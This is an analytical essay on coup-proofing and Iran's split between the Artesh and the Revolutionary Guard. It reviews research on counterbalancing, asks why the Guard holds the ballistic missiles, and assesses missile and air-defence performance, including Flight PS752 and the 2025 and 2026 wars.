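A country with one army scores 1 ÷ 1² = 1. A country with two equal armies scores 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If one of the two armies has 90 percent of the troops, the score is only about 1.2. Squaring the shares gives small forces little weight, which is sensible because a palace guard of 500 men doesn't balance an army of 100,000.

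To see how this works for Iran, suppose the Artesh has 350,000 ground troops and the Guard has 100,000. These are round figures for illustration.

1. The total is 450,000, so the Artesh's share is 0.778 and the Guard's is 0.222.
2. The squares of the shares are 0.605 and 0.049, which add up to 0.654.
3. Dividing 1 by 0.654 gives about 1.53.

Iran would therefore count as having about one and a half armies. Published estimates of the two forces' total strength give similar results, 1.57 with the Iran Primer's figures for 2019 and 1.75 with the higher estimates. But those totals include sailors and airmen, who don't belong in the calculation.

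The Basij, a paramilitary organisation that the Guard controls, makes the result less certain. Counting it as a third organisation with 100,000 active members would raise Iran's score from 1.53 to 2.12. Either choice is defensible, because the Basij has its own structure and recruits but would be unlikely to defend the Supreme Leader against the Guard.

The score also leaves out missile crews, because they aren't ground-combat troops. If the Supreme Leader moved every ballistic missile and its crew to the Artesh, it would be the most important transfer of weapons Iran could make between its two militaries, but the country's score would still be 1.53. Counting all of the Aerospace Force's roughly 15,000 people in the Guard's total would raise the score to 1.59, and moving them to the Artesh would lower it only to 1.51.

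### Why other researchers disagree

In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell (2012) expected rival forces to make a coup harder to organise. Powell also considered keeping soldiers happy with money and equipment, which may make them less willing to attempt a coup but better able to carry one out. This problem is known as the guardianship dilemma, and Iran's rulers face a version of it with the Guard itself. Powell found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their success. But countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts, and those attempts succeeded less often.

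Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, thought that a null result like this might arise because a straight line fitted to a U-shaped pattern can look flat. They argued that dividing the military lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, and that further division may raise it again. Using data for 1975 to 1999, they found strong support for this pattern in coup attempts but not in coup outcomes.

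Iran scores 1.53 or 2.12, depending on how the Basij is counted. If this finding is right, a more even balance among Iran's forces would make coup attempts rarer at 1.53, but 2.12 is just past the point where that effect reverses. A score of about two also doesn't necessarily mean two equal armies, because the formula can give the same score to a country with one large army and two small rivals.

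*Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) combines sixteen indicators into one index for 76 countries from 1965 to 2005. Half of the indicators concern security forces. The others cover civilians in cabinet posts, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. Scores run from about −1.8 to 1.9. In the simplest model, a country one point higher on the index had about 35 percent lower odds of a coup attempt in a given year, and the odds of a successful coup were lower by about the same amount. After Jin allowed for democracy and income per person, only the effect on attempts remained statistically significant.

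| Study | Measure of coup-proofing | Coup attempts | Coup success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Effective number of ground forces | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Powell | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Effective number of ground forces | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then possibly more | Predicted curve not supported |
| De Bruin | Forces outside the military's chain of command | No fewer, and more in the year after a new force appears | Less likely |
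| Jin | Index of sixteen indicators | Fewer | No significant effect after controls |

De Bruin and Jin ask different questions, although their findings seem almost exactly opposed. De Bruin asks how likely a coup is to succeed once attempted. Jin's test of success covers every country in every year, including the great majority with no attempt, so fewer attempts would produce fewer successful coups in those data even if each attempt were just as likely to succeed. Jin's index also includes purges and cabinet appointments, so it can't isolate the effect of rival forces.

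The choice of measure probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The effective number can treat an army and a marine corps as rivals even if both answer to the same general. It also relies on troop figures from the *Military Balance*, an annual survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and some scholars doubt that the figures are consistent or accurate enough to compare countries. Jin instead uses De Bruin's data on security forces, and counts a military unit as a counterweight only if it is outside the regular chain of command and within 60 miles (about 97 km) of the capital. That rule would include the Guard's infantry in Tehran but not its missile base near Kermanshah.

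Coup attempts are also hard to study because plotters choose when to make them. If a rival force deters all but the best-prepared plotters, the few who still try might succeed as often as before, and a researcher looking only at success rates would wrongly conclude that the force did nothing. This matters less for De Bruin's result, since she found no fall in attempts. But plots that collapse before an attempt leave little evidence, so nobody knows how many coups a rival force prevents at that stage.

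Gutmann remains "unimpressed" by the power of counterbalancing to prevent coups, and sees De Bruin's findings as consistent with that view. He bases it on a study in which he, Gassebner and Voigt tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million versions of a statistical model, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They were looking for causes whose link to coups didn't depend on which other variables the model included. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out.

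*The Myth of Coup-proofing* (Albrecht 2015) is similarly sceptical about the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups there became rarer, and coup-proofing helped to end the rapid succession of coups in countries like Syria, but Albrecht argues that rulers still faced a high risk over their whole time in office. These findings are compatible because a lower annual risk can add up to the same total over a longer rule. A ruler with a 4 percent chance of falling to a coup each year has about a one in three chance of falling within ten years. If he halves the annual risk and rules for twenty years, his total chance is still about one in three, but he has had ten more years in power, which most rulers would want.

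De Bruin's measure comes closest to what counterbalancing means, so her finding that rival forces help defeat coups deserves the most weight. It's reasonable to think the Guard has made a successful coup by the Artesh less likely. The evidence that its existence deters Artesh officers from plotting is much weaker.

Fear of coups alone also does not explain the Guard's growth. Böhmelt and his colleagues cite earlier work finding that states facing serious external threats invested less in coup-proofing, presumably because they needed a united army. Iran, however, expanded the Guard fastest while Iraq was invading the country. Its leaders may have feared the Artesh even more than most rulers in their position would, or by then they may have valued the Guard mainly as a second army to send to the front.

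Böhmelt and colleagues also found that rulers seem to copy each other. In data on 145 states from 1976 to 2005, countries that had experienced coups tended to follow the counterbalancing of other countries with a similar history. Sharing a type of government didn't have this effect. A ruler may therefore build a parallel army partly because of what he has seen happen elsewhere, as well as what he knows about his own officers.

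### Do coup-proofed states seek more destructive weapons?

Coup-proofing can also affect which weapons a state pursues. A ruler who promotes officers for loyalty and keeps his forces from talking to each other weakens his army. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue that when such a ruler faces a foreign enemy, he tries to make up for that weakness, and may seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or allies.

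Iraq in the 1980s is an example. Saddam Hussein needed more troops against Iran but feared that a larger army would endanger him at home, so his government began using chemical weapons to support the troops it had. Iran's leaders also put loyalty ahead of fighting ability. Once their forces had driven back the Iraqi advance and a new group of commanders had gained experience, Khomeini again purged officers who had served the Shah.

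Brown and his colleagues tested the argument on countries worldwide from 1970 to 2001. They measured counterbalancing by the logarithm of the effective number of forces, so going from one force to two counts as much as going from two to four. They also accounted for how threatening each country's surroundings were, including disputes short of war. When testing which countries were pursuing a type of weapon, they excluded those that already had it. South Africa, for example, re-entered the test after it dismantled its nuclear arsenal.

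As predicted, states that had coup-proofed their militaries were more likely to pursue these weapons and to form alliances. The article's most striking figures, though, are about rule by an ethnic or religious minority. The predicted probability of having nuclear weapons is 98.4 percent for minority regimes and 42.6 percent for others. Few countries have ever had nuclear weapons, so both figures must describe a state that was already unusually likely to have them. They don't measure the effect of a parallel army, and they don't apply to Iran, where about nine in ten people share the rulers' branch of Islam.

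The finding about alliances may not always hold. *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies* (McWard and Yoon 2024) used De Bruin's data and found that coup-proofing can make an alliance less likely in some circumstances. A ruler with a weakened army has more reason to want an ally but is less useful to one. If potential allies turn him down, powerful weapons become more attractive.

The test stops at 2001 because data on disputes between states were not available in the right form for later years. It therefore covers Iran's purges, its war with Iraq and the start of the Amad Plan, but not the exposure of the nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in 2002 or the handover of the Shahab-3 to the Guard in 2003.

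The data on weapons are also doubtful, because states hide these programmes. The dataset lists Peru as suspected of pursuing chemical weapons, but none of the experts Brown and his colleagues consulted could say definitely whether it had. The researchers argue that such gaps should make a real relationship harder to find, which would strengthen their result. That is right if programmes are missing more or less at random. But if foreign intelligence services watched coup-prone dictatorships like Iraq more closely than other states, they would have discovered more programmes there, and the data would exaggerate the link.

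The weapons might also cause the division of the army, if a state that acquires them sets up a separate force to look after them. Brown and his colleagues reply that the effective number leaves out people whose main job is to maintain such weapons, as well as the pilots and submariners who would deliver them, so a new weapons force should hardly affect the score. This answers the objection well, but leaving these people out also means that the study can't explain who gets the weapons.

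It may help explain why Iran wanted powerful missiles so badly. Conventional missiles weren't among the weapons tested, but Iran used them in a similar way, to make up for an air force it could neither trust nor repair. The missiles would have filled that gap just as well if the Artesh had fired them.

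## Is missile custody really a guard against coups?

Holding the missiles probably helps the Guard protect the Supreme Leader from a coup a little, but that doesn't seem to be why it holds them. The Guard set up Iran's first missile force during the war with Iraq, and no later leader had a strong reason to transfer it to the regular army (the Artesh). Fear of the Artesh matters mainly because it was one reason the Guard was created.

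### What would stop a coup directly

Iran's government can guard against a coup directly, by finding the plotters beforehand or defeating them when they act, or indirectly, by leaving the Artesh with less power to attempt a coup or make threats.

Artesh officers in Tehran who wanted to seize the Leader's office and the state broadcaster would first have to keep their plan secret. *The Islamic Republic's Art of Survival* (Golkar 2013), a study for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, describes counterintelligence organisations throughout the armed forces, with agents in units as small as a platoon who answer to the Leader rather than the unit's commander. Clerics in the same units report anyone whose beliefs seem doubtful, and no officer can be promoted without their office's approval.

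If the plotters attempted a coup anyway, they would have to beat the Guard's troops in the capital. These include the Vali-Amr corps, which protects the Leader, and the Ansar al-Mahdi corps, which protects other senior officials. The Basij could also block the streets around a ministry or a television station.

The Artesh is larger than the Guard, but that may not help coup plotters in its ranks much. Golkar (2019), in *The Supreme Leader and the Guard*, puts the Artesh at 130,000 professionals and 220,000 conscripts, and the Guard at 130,000 professionals and 50,000 conscripts. On these figures, the Artesh's whole advantage is in conscripts, who serve for 18 to 24 months and have little reason to die for a coup. The Guard is more selective about its conscripts. Since 2010 it has preferred active Basij members, and in the big cities it takes only them.

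Missiles could directly help the Guard stop a coup in at least one way. The Nojeh plotters of 1980 needed a runway, and today the Guard could wreck one before any aircraft took off. But Nojeh is only about 250 km from Tehran, so a short-range missile or a drone would be enough. The Guard would also have to learn of the plot in time, and if it did, it could arrest the pilots instead.

### How custody could help indirectly

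An Artesh commander with strategic missiles could threaten to strike Tehran unless the Leader met his demands, without having to capture the city. He could also threaten to fire at Israel and leave the regime to face the retaliation.

Keeping strategic missiles from the Artesh does little to protect Tehran, which Artesh aircraft can already bomb. It does more to make it harder for the Artesh to threaten to start a war. The Artesh has drones that can reach Israel, but a few slow drones are less likely to provoke massive retaliation than a salvo of ballistic missiles. This benefits the Leader, though no Iranian leader is known to have given it as a reason for the policy.

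Missiles could also shift money and prestige to the Guard. Money the Guard spends on missiles can't buy tanks for the Artesh. But missile spending doesn't add infantry to protect the Leader's office. Holding the missiles also hasn't always given the Guard priority for other equipment. *Pasdaran Incorporated* (Arasli, 2010), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists Iran's main arms purchases from the Soviet Union and Russia between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, including T-72 tanks, MiG-29 and Su-24 jets, long-range air-defence missiles and Kilo-class submarines. The government favoured the Artesh with these weapons, while the Guard, which already held the ballistic missiles, had to make do with captured Iraqi equipment and simpler weapons from China and North Korea.

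The Guard's prestige can also work against the Leader by causing resentment in the Artesh. In February 2009 the Artesh's commander, Ataollah Salehi, published an article complaining that Guard-controlled media gave the Guard all the credit for the war with Iraq. De Bruin's work suggests that such resentment can make officers more willing to attempt a coup.

The most convincing indirect benefit is that Iran depends less on the Artesh for its defence. When Iraq invaded, the regime had to free pilots it had imprisoned over the Nojeh plot, and officers whom a ruler can't replace can bargain with him. Once Iran had missiles, it could hit a distant enemy even if every Artesh pilot refused to fly. It still needed the Artesh, because strategic missiles can't hold a border or shoot down a bomber.

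### What specialists say about motive

A leader could get all these benefits even if he had given the Guard the missiles for other reasons. Showing that coup-proofing was the motive would require evidence of what Iran's leaders intended.

Golkar, a political scientist who has written about the Guard for more than a decade, writes in his 2019 paper that Khomeini founded it to create "a check on the Artesh and thereby coup-proof the military". In a 2025 article, he describes the whole military structure as a way to prevent internal threats such as a coup.

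His 2013 study names four ways in which the regime prevents coups: parallel forces, surveillance, indoctrination and giving officers a stake in business. Control of the missiles isn't one of them. His 2019 paper instead connects the growth of the missile programmes to the American invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. The regime felt in greater danger, and the Guard responded with a doctrine for fighting a stronger enemy, which involved more missiles, decentralised ground forces, new naval tactics and allied militias abroad. The invasions can explain why the Guard wanted many more missiles, but not how it first got them, since it had been firing them since 1985.

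Ghoshal comes closest to the coup-proofing explanation, but she mentions doubts about the Artesh's ability as well as its loyalty. Doubts about ability are a different motive, because a leader might keep missiles from an officer he considers loyal but incompetent.

Arasli gives more weight to mismanagement. In Arasli's account, the clerics gave the Guard one task after another to secure their own survival, and failed to maintain any rival strong enough to restrain it. Golkar's *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which each crisis brought the Guard a new mission, more resources and greater autonomy. If so, there may never have been a single decision about the missiles with a single motive behind it.

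### The rival explanations

Four other explanations could account for the Guard's custody of the missiles. More than one could be true, but each implies a somewhat different pattern in which force gets which weapons, and when.

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main reason |
|---|---|
| Coup-proofing | Leaders keep the weapons most useful in a coup away from the Artesh |
| Inheritance | Each force keeps the kinds of weapon it started with, even when leaders' trust in it changes |
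| A weak air force | Iran builds missiles because it can't buy or maintain enough good aircraft, but either force could hold them |
| Lobbying by the Guard | The Guard asks for missiles and gets them over objections, and wins other prized weapons too |
| Arming allies | The Guard takes over the missiles when it begins supplying them abroad |

Inheritance best explains which force holds which weapons. The Artesh inherited the Shah's tanks and aircraft but no missile force, because he had tried and failed to buy missiles from the United States, as Hamshahri notes. The Guard trained its first missile crews in 1984. New weapons then mostly went to the force that already operated something similar, so the Artesh got the T-72s and MiG-29s and the Guard got the Shahab-3. Both forces now have long-range drones, which neither inherited.

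The Guard also kept its wartime suppliers. Mohsen Rafiqdoust, its minister at the time, recalled in an interview reported by Al-Monitor (2016) that his first purchase was 2,000 Kalashnikov rifles and 500 grenade launchers. He later bought from Syria and Libya, and finally North Korea. So when Iran wanted better missiles, the Guard already knew the sellers.

Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because Iran's leaders did sometimes reorganise their forces. In 1998, during a crisis with the Taliban, they gave the Artesh its own commander-in-chief, as the Guard already had. In 2019 Khamenei created a separate Artesh air defence service. He could have moved the missiles too but didn't, perhaps because he was content with the existing arrangement. PeaceRep, a research consortium led by the University of Edinburgh, argues that Iran's reliance on missiles, drones and militias has served it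 well, and that the regime is therefore unlikely to attempt a major change.

The weakness of the air force explains why Iran wanted missiles. *Passive Defense Measures in Saving Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (Atashjameh, 2024) attributes the programme to sanctions and limits on air power. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (2019) describes the arsenal as part of a strategy for deterring a stronger enemy. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, Iran worried most about the United States and Israel, whose air forces it could not have matched even if sellers had offered it modern jets.

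But Iran could have used missiles to make up for its weak air force without giving them to the Guard. The United States gave its land-based intercontinental missiles to its air force, while the Soviet Union created a new branch of its regular military for them in 1959. Coup-proofing also helped weaken Iran's air force, since the purges removed many of the people who flew and maintained the planes. Brown, Fariss and McMahon proposed this link between coup-proofing and the search for more destructive weapons. In Iran, coup-proofing probably increased the demand for missiles, but that demand doesn't determine which force should fire them.

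The Guard pushed for what it wanted. Its commander, Mohsen Rezaei, requested the 1985 order that Khomeini issued over other leaders' objections. According to Mehrabi's *Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam* (2019), Rezaei recalled that even after the foreign missiles arrived, the Guard knew it would have to build its own. In 2018, researchers in California studying Iranian television programmes about Tehrani Moghaddam found signs that he had helped develop a secret missile facility in the desert.

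The Guard's lobbying didn't always work. It lost out to the Artesh over the Soviet and Russian weapons, and it had to accept a limit on missile range. It also may not have initiated everything that outsiders blamed it for. Many observers held the Guard's hardliners responsible when Iran tested a long-range missile in October 2015, three months after signing the nuclear deal, but Hassan Firouzabadi, then the chief of staff, later said that Khamenei had prepared the test meticulously. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, points out that his remarks don't show how far Guard generals influenced Khamenei's thinking.

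Arming allies better explains why the Guard has kept the missiles than why it first acquired them, since it wanted the first ones for use against Iraq. Ghoshal describes how the Guard has helped Hezbollah build missile facilities in Lebanon and helped the Houthis in Yemen improve old Soviet missiles. If the Artesh held Iran's missiles, the Quds Force might have to ask a rival service for weapons and instructors. But the Guard could still supply its allies from its own factories, whoever held the arsenal at home.

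### Why did the Artesh keep the tanks and aircraft?

Iran's leaders left the Artesh its tanks and aircraft even after the Nojeh plot, and later bought it better ones, including the Su-24 bomber. More recently, they have tried to buy Su-35 fighters from Russia, which Carl connects to their wish for a more offensive air force. If they had divided the weapons mainly to prevent a coup, they would probably have taken tanks and aircraft away from the Artesh. It would be odd to offer such planes to a service they seriously expected to attack them.

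Arasli suggests that the government may have divided the weapons on purpose after the war so that it could control both forces. The Guard had missiles but few modern tanks or jets, while the Artesh had tanks and jets but no strategic missiles. Each would need the other in a war, and neither could easily dominate the country. This could well have been the aim of Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, president from 1989 to 1997, who wanted to limit the Guard's power.

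This theory could explain almost any division of weapons. If the Artesh had received the missiles and the Guard the T-72s, each force would still have lacked something. The theory also implies that Iran's leaders suspected the Guard as much as the Artesh. Evidence that a leader had refused an Artesh request for long-range missiles because he feared a coup would make the theory much stronger, but no such refusal is publicly known.

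The Artesh's own missiles are another difficulty for the coup explanation. Their ranges are below 500 km, far too short to reach Israel, but their launchers are mobile, and a missile with a range of 300 km could hit Tehran from near Hamadan. The range limit therefore wouldn't stop the Artesh from firing on the capital during a coup. A simpler explanation is that the Artesh defends the borders, so it needs weapons to use against troops and bases on the other side.

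The Artesh's tanks may pose little risk of a coup, since many of its brigades are near the borders, hundreds of kilometres from Tehran, and agents watch their officers. But the regime could also have kept Artesh missile crews far from the capital and watched them just as closely.

### The appointment of June 2025

Khamenei made Abdolrahim Mousavi, then commander of the Artesh, chief of the General Staff on 13 June 2025. Mousavi was the first Artesh officer to hold the post. Firouzabadi, who came from the Basij and had no earlier military experience, had held it for 27 years, and a Guard officer had succeeded him.

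This would have been a strange choice if Khamenei had still seen the Artesh as the most likely source of a coup. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat, told Newsweek that the leaders of the two forces no longer differed much in ideology, because Khamenei had made the key appointments in both since 1989. The missiles stayed with the Guard even though the leadership seemed to trust senior Artesh officers more than it had in the 1980s, which fits inheritance better than coup-proofing.

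But the appointment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Khamenei could trust Mousavi without trusting the thousands of officers below him. Khamenei had already made Mousavi deputy chief of the General Staff in July 2016, according to Al-Monitor's *Khamenei shakes up Iran's armed forces* (2016). Shafaq News' *Khamenei appoints new IRGC and armed forces chiefs after commanders killed* describes Mousavi as a close military confidant of Khamenei. With senior commanders dead and Israeli aircraft overhead, an experienced man whom Khamenei knew well was an obvious choice.

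Khamenei also gave command of wartime operations to someone other than Mousavi. In the same round of decrees, he put Ali Shadmani, a Guard officer who died within days, in charge of the Khatam ol Anbia headquarters. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that Shadmani's reported successor, Ali Abdollahi, had also held senior posts in the Guard. Mousavi might not have found many allies on his own staff either. According to Golkar's 2013 study, Guard officers held six of the General Staff's eight deputy posts in 2010, and all four of the main ones after a reorganisation.

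Appointments to the Leader's central counterintelligence office are less publicised but may be more revealing. The office oversees counterintelligence in every part of the armed forces, including the Guard, and Golkar found that all three of its heads between 1989 and 2013 were Artesh officers. A disloyal head could have hidden a plot or invented one, and no wartime emergency forced Khamenei to choose these men. Golkar interprets the appointments as a way to balance the two forces. Khamenei seems to have been willing to give Artesh officers very sensitive work when he trusted them personally, and he sometimes used them to watch the Guard.

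His son has kept an Artesh officer in a senior post, though no longer the highest one. In August 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei made Abdollahi head of the General Staff, with Kioumars Heydari, from the Artesh, as deputy, The Jerusalem Post reported. *Iran's New War Cabinet Is Really an Old One* (Vatanka, 2026) lists these two posts and four others: two commands in the Guard, the Guard's deputy command and the leadership of the Basij. Heydari began his career as a Basij volunteer, and Britain has sanctioned him for his part in suppressing protests in 2019 and 2022. His record suggests that an Artesh officer can rise high by proving his loyalty to the regime.

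### How much does coup-proofing explain?

One way to judge this is to imagine Iran's leaders losing their fear of the Artesh at different dates. If they had trusted it from 1979, they might still have wanted a militia to fight their armed rivals, but they would have had less reason to build a second army. Libya's Scuds would quite possibly have gone to the Artesh's artillery. If they had begun to trust it only in 1984, the Guard would probably still have got the missiles, because it was already able to seek them out. By the time the Shahab-3 was ready in 2003, even a fully trusted Artesh would have had no crews for it.

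Coup-proofing explains much of why Iran has a Guard, but only a small part of why the Guard still has the missiles. It may have given later leaders another reason to leave them there, particularly since Guard custody made those leaders less dependent on the Artesh. Inheritance explains more, and what the Guard inherited became so valuable because the air force was weak.

Fear of a coup by the Guard, rather than the Artesh, could still help keep the missiles where they are. A Supreme Leader who moved them to the Artesh would take money and status from the organisation that surrounds his office, so he might leave them with the Guard even if he trusted the Artesh completely.

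## How did the divided military perform in the wars of 2025 and 2026?

Iran's missile crews kept firing through both wars, although Israel and the United States killed many of their commanders. Having two militaries probably did some harm, most clearly in air defence, but Iran's biggest problem was that its enemies controlled the sky. The most serious doubts in 2026 about who controlled Iranian forces concerned the Guard itself, not its relations with the Artesh.

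Research on coup-proofing generally finds that counterbalancing lowers a country's fighting power. Forces that train apart don't learn each other's procedures, and they may buy radios and radars that don't work together. Each also has a reason to keep information to itself. The damage may vary by location. *Capital gains* (2026) starts from the idea that government troops fight worse the further they are from the capital, and examines how counterbalancing changes that.

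Most of this research concerns armies fighting on the ground, while Iran fought its recent wars mainly with missiles, drones and air defences. A Guard missile crew can fire at Israel without help from the Artesh, but air defence crews from the two forces have to coordinate because they watch the same sky and must agree on which aircraft are hostile.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 a Guard air defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, about five minutes after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier the Guard had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in revenge for the American killing of Qasem Soleimani, the Quds Force commander. Iran's air defences were on alert for a counterattack, but the government had left Tehran's main airport open.

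Iran's civil aviation authority published its account that July. It described a chain of mistakes:

1. The crew had recently moved its launcher and failed to allow for this when setting up the equipment. Directions on its radar were therefore wrong by 107 degrees, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020).
2. The military's air defence coordination centre cleared the airliner for take-off.
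3. The crew's operator saw the airliner on the faulty radar and took it for a threat heading towards Tehran.
4. He reported it to his superiors and heard nothing back. Recordings indicate that the coordination centre never received his message, Janes (2020) reported. The centre might have spotted the error if it had, since it had cleared the flight only four minutes earlier.
5. He fired anyway. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) notes that Iranian procedure forbade a crew to do this without explicit orders.

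Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents in the disaster, set up its own forensic team. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), put much more of the blame on the operator's superiors. The team calculated that the error, which Iran's final report gave as 105 degrees, would have made the airliner seem to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. This error should have been obvious to the officers directly above the crew. The rules required crews to consult those officers when identifying aircraft, so the team's factual analysis concludes that the crew and the officers had very likely already discussed earlier flights from the same airport that morning. Another coordination centre had civilian radar and flight data for PS752, but Iran never showed whether anyone passed this on to the crew, according to the chapter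 *Command and Control Failures*.

The crew belonged to the Guard, while an Artesh general, Abdolrahim Mousavi, headed the national air defence headquarters. *Annex B* of the Canadian report says this dual structure makes it hard to establish who effectively controls Iran's airspace during an alert. The lost message could be an example, if it disappeared between the crew and the headquarters.

But neither inquiry showed that the division between the two militaries caused the disaster. A united force can make similar mistakes, as the US Navy did in 1988 when its cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The downing of PS752 is good evidence that Iranian air defence units were badly coordinated, but only suggestive evidence that this was because Iran has two militaries.

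### How reliable were the missiles before 2025?

The Guard's missile crews had fired at foreign targets several times before the June 2025 war. Eisenstadt collected figures for four of these attacks.

| Attack | Missiles fired | Reached the target area | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Syria, June 2017 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| American forces in Iraq, January 2020 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Israel, April 2024 | About 120 | About half | About 50% |
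| Israel, October 2024 | 200 | 180 | 90% |

For the two attacks on Israel, the table counts all missiles that reached the country, including the majority that Israel's own defences then stopped. The first two percentages mean little, because one more failure in 2017 would have cut the share from 57 to 43 percent. Eisenstadt couldn't tell whether the failures came from bad design, poor quality control or sabotage.

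Judging Iran's missiles by the April 2024 attack can underrate them. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* questions the common claim that half of them fail, which goes back to American officials' comments about that attack. A second post on the site, *A Firstful of Interceptors*, uses video of the October attack to count 165 missiles still approaching their targets. If 180 had survived the launch phase, interceptors had stopped at most 15 in the middle of their flight.

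The improvement in October may be partly due to newer missiles, but it at least shows that the Guard could organise a large attack in which most missiles worked. The Guard did not need to coordinate with the Artesh to do so.

### June 2025

Israel began the war on 13 June by killing the men who would have organised Iran's response. They included the commander of the Guard, Hossein Salami, the chief of the General Staff, and Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who had run the Aerospace Force since 2009. Israel also killed several of Hajizadeh's senior officers.

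Iran did not fire its first ballistic missiles at Israel until that evening. The loss of its commanders may have caused the delay, but the missiles also weren't ready. *The 12-Day War Part II* (2025), on the blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, explains that Iran kept most of them in tunnels, so crews had to drive the launchers out and spread them out before Israeli aircraft could trap them inside.

Over 12 days Iran fired about 550 to 570 ballistic missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026). The rate soon fell, and Iran fired more than 20 missiles on only five of the nine days from 16 to 24 June, according to JINSA's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025). JINSA calculated that if the salvos had kept shrinking at their typical rate of 35 percent, Iran would have fired fewer than five missiles a day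 by 27 June. FPRI noted that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers.

The missiles Iran did fire seem to have become more effective. Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, gives JINSA's estimate that 8 percent hit Israel in the first half of the war and 16 percent in the second. This may not mean that Iran became twice as good at getting past the defences, because the figures include missiles that Israel deliberately let land in open areas. Israel had good reason to save interceptors. *The Next 72 Hours in Iran*, a Hudson Institute assessment (Kasapoğlu, 2026), reports that the United States alone fired about 150 THAAD interceptors and 80 ship-launched SM-3s during the war.

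### The 40-day war of 2026

The second war started with even heavier losses among Iran's leaders. The strikes of 28 February killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and Kasapoğlu lists the Guard's commander, Mohammad Pakpour, and the defence minister among the reported dead. This time Iran answered on the same day, firing about 170 ballistic missiles at Israel by Kasapoğlu's count. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected another 137, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026).

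| | June 2025 | 28 February to 8 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles fired | About 550–570 | More than 1,400 |
| Average per day | About 47 | About 35 |
| Main targets | Israel | Israel, American bases and the Gulf states |
| Israeli claims about launchers | 120 destroyed | About half lost in 36 hours; 70 percent disabled by day 16 |

The launch totals are from FDD's Long War Journal. They include short-range missiles, so the two wars' daily averages can't be used to directly compare attacks on Israel.

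Iran's rate of fire fell sharply in the first few days. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* estimated a drop of 90 percent, compared with 82 percent over the first five days in June 2025. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests several possible reasons. American and Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers and missiles, the deaths of commanders may have disrupted the chain of command, and Iran may have been rationing what it had left.

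But the decline stopped. The UAE engaged 10 ballistic missiles on 17 March, and Binnie saw no apparent reduction there since the third day of the war. *Iran's operational momentum contradicts US claims of capacity loss* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Iran fired about 200 missiles at Israel in one week at the end of March, 31 percent of all it had fired at Israel so far. That week was about a fifth of the war up to that point, so Iran was firing at Israel faster than its average for the war. This is hard to reconcile with a missile force that had nearly collapsed in early March.

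Israeli sources put Iran's launcher losses at about half after 36 hours, and CSIS cites the Israeli military's figure of 70 percent disabled by day 16. In late May, FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) estimated the loss at about half. Either the earlier claims were too high or Iran had repaired and dug out many of its launchers.

FDD also cites an Israeli air force official's estimate that, of the 2,500 missiles able to reach Israel in February, just over 1,000 remained on 5 April. Nearly 1,500 were gone, but Iran had fired only about 650 at Israel by the start of April. Most of the other 850 or so must have been destroyed, buried or fired at other countries. If the estimate is right, Iran may have lost more of its longer-range missiles on the ground than it fired at Israel.

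Missile crews may have been under severe strain. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) relays Israeli claims that missile units suffered from low morale and absenteeism, and that some soldiers refused to go to launch sites for fear of air strikes. Israel had an interest in spreading such stories, so they need independent support. Some refusals would be unsurprising, though, because driving a launcher into the open could be fatal.

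Iran could still attack after the ceasefire of 8 April. FDD's Long War Journal lists nine smaller ballistic missile attacks between that day and 27 June, including one of about 30 missiles at Israel on 7 June. Iran also kept building missiles, although US defense secretary Pete Hegseth had declared in April that it no longer could. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, attributes this to parts stockpiled before the war and others bought abroad.

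### What is mosaic defence?

Many analysts credit decentralised command with keeping Iran in the war. This approach follows a Guard doctrine called "mosaic defence", which took shape after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Mohan recounts that Saddam Hussein's army depended heavily on Baghdad and collapsed in about 26 days. In 2005 Mohammad Ali Jafari, then head of the Guard's Centre for Strategic Studies, oversaw the drafting of the doctrine to avoid this weakness, and Khamenei authorised it.

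Jafari soon became the Guard's commander. In September 2008, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel*, he divided the force into 31 provincial corps, one for each province and another for the city of Tehran. Iran added a province in 2010, which probably explains why Carl counts 32. Each corps could call on the local Basij and fight in its own area without the centre's permission. The American analyst Michael Connell warned that this could lead to unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf.

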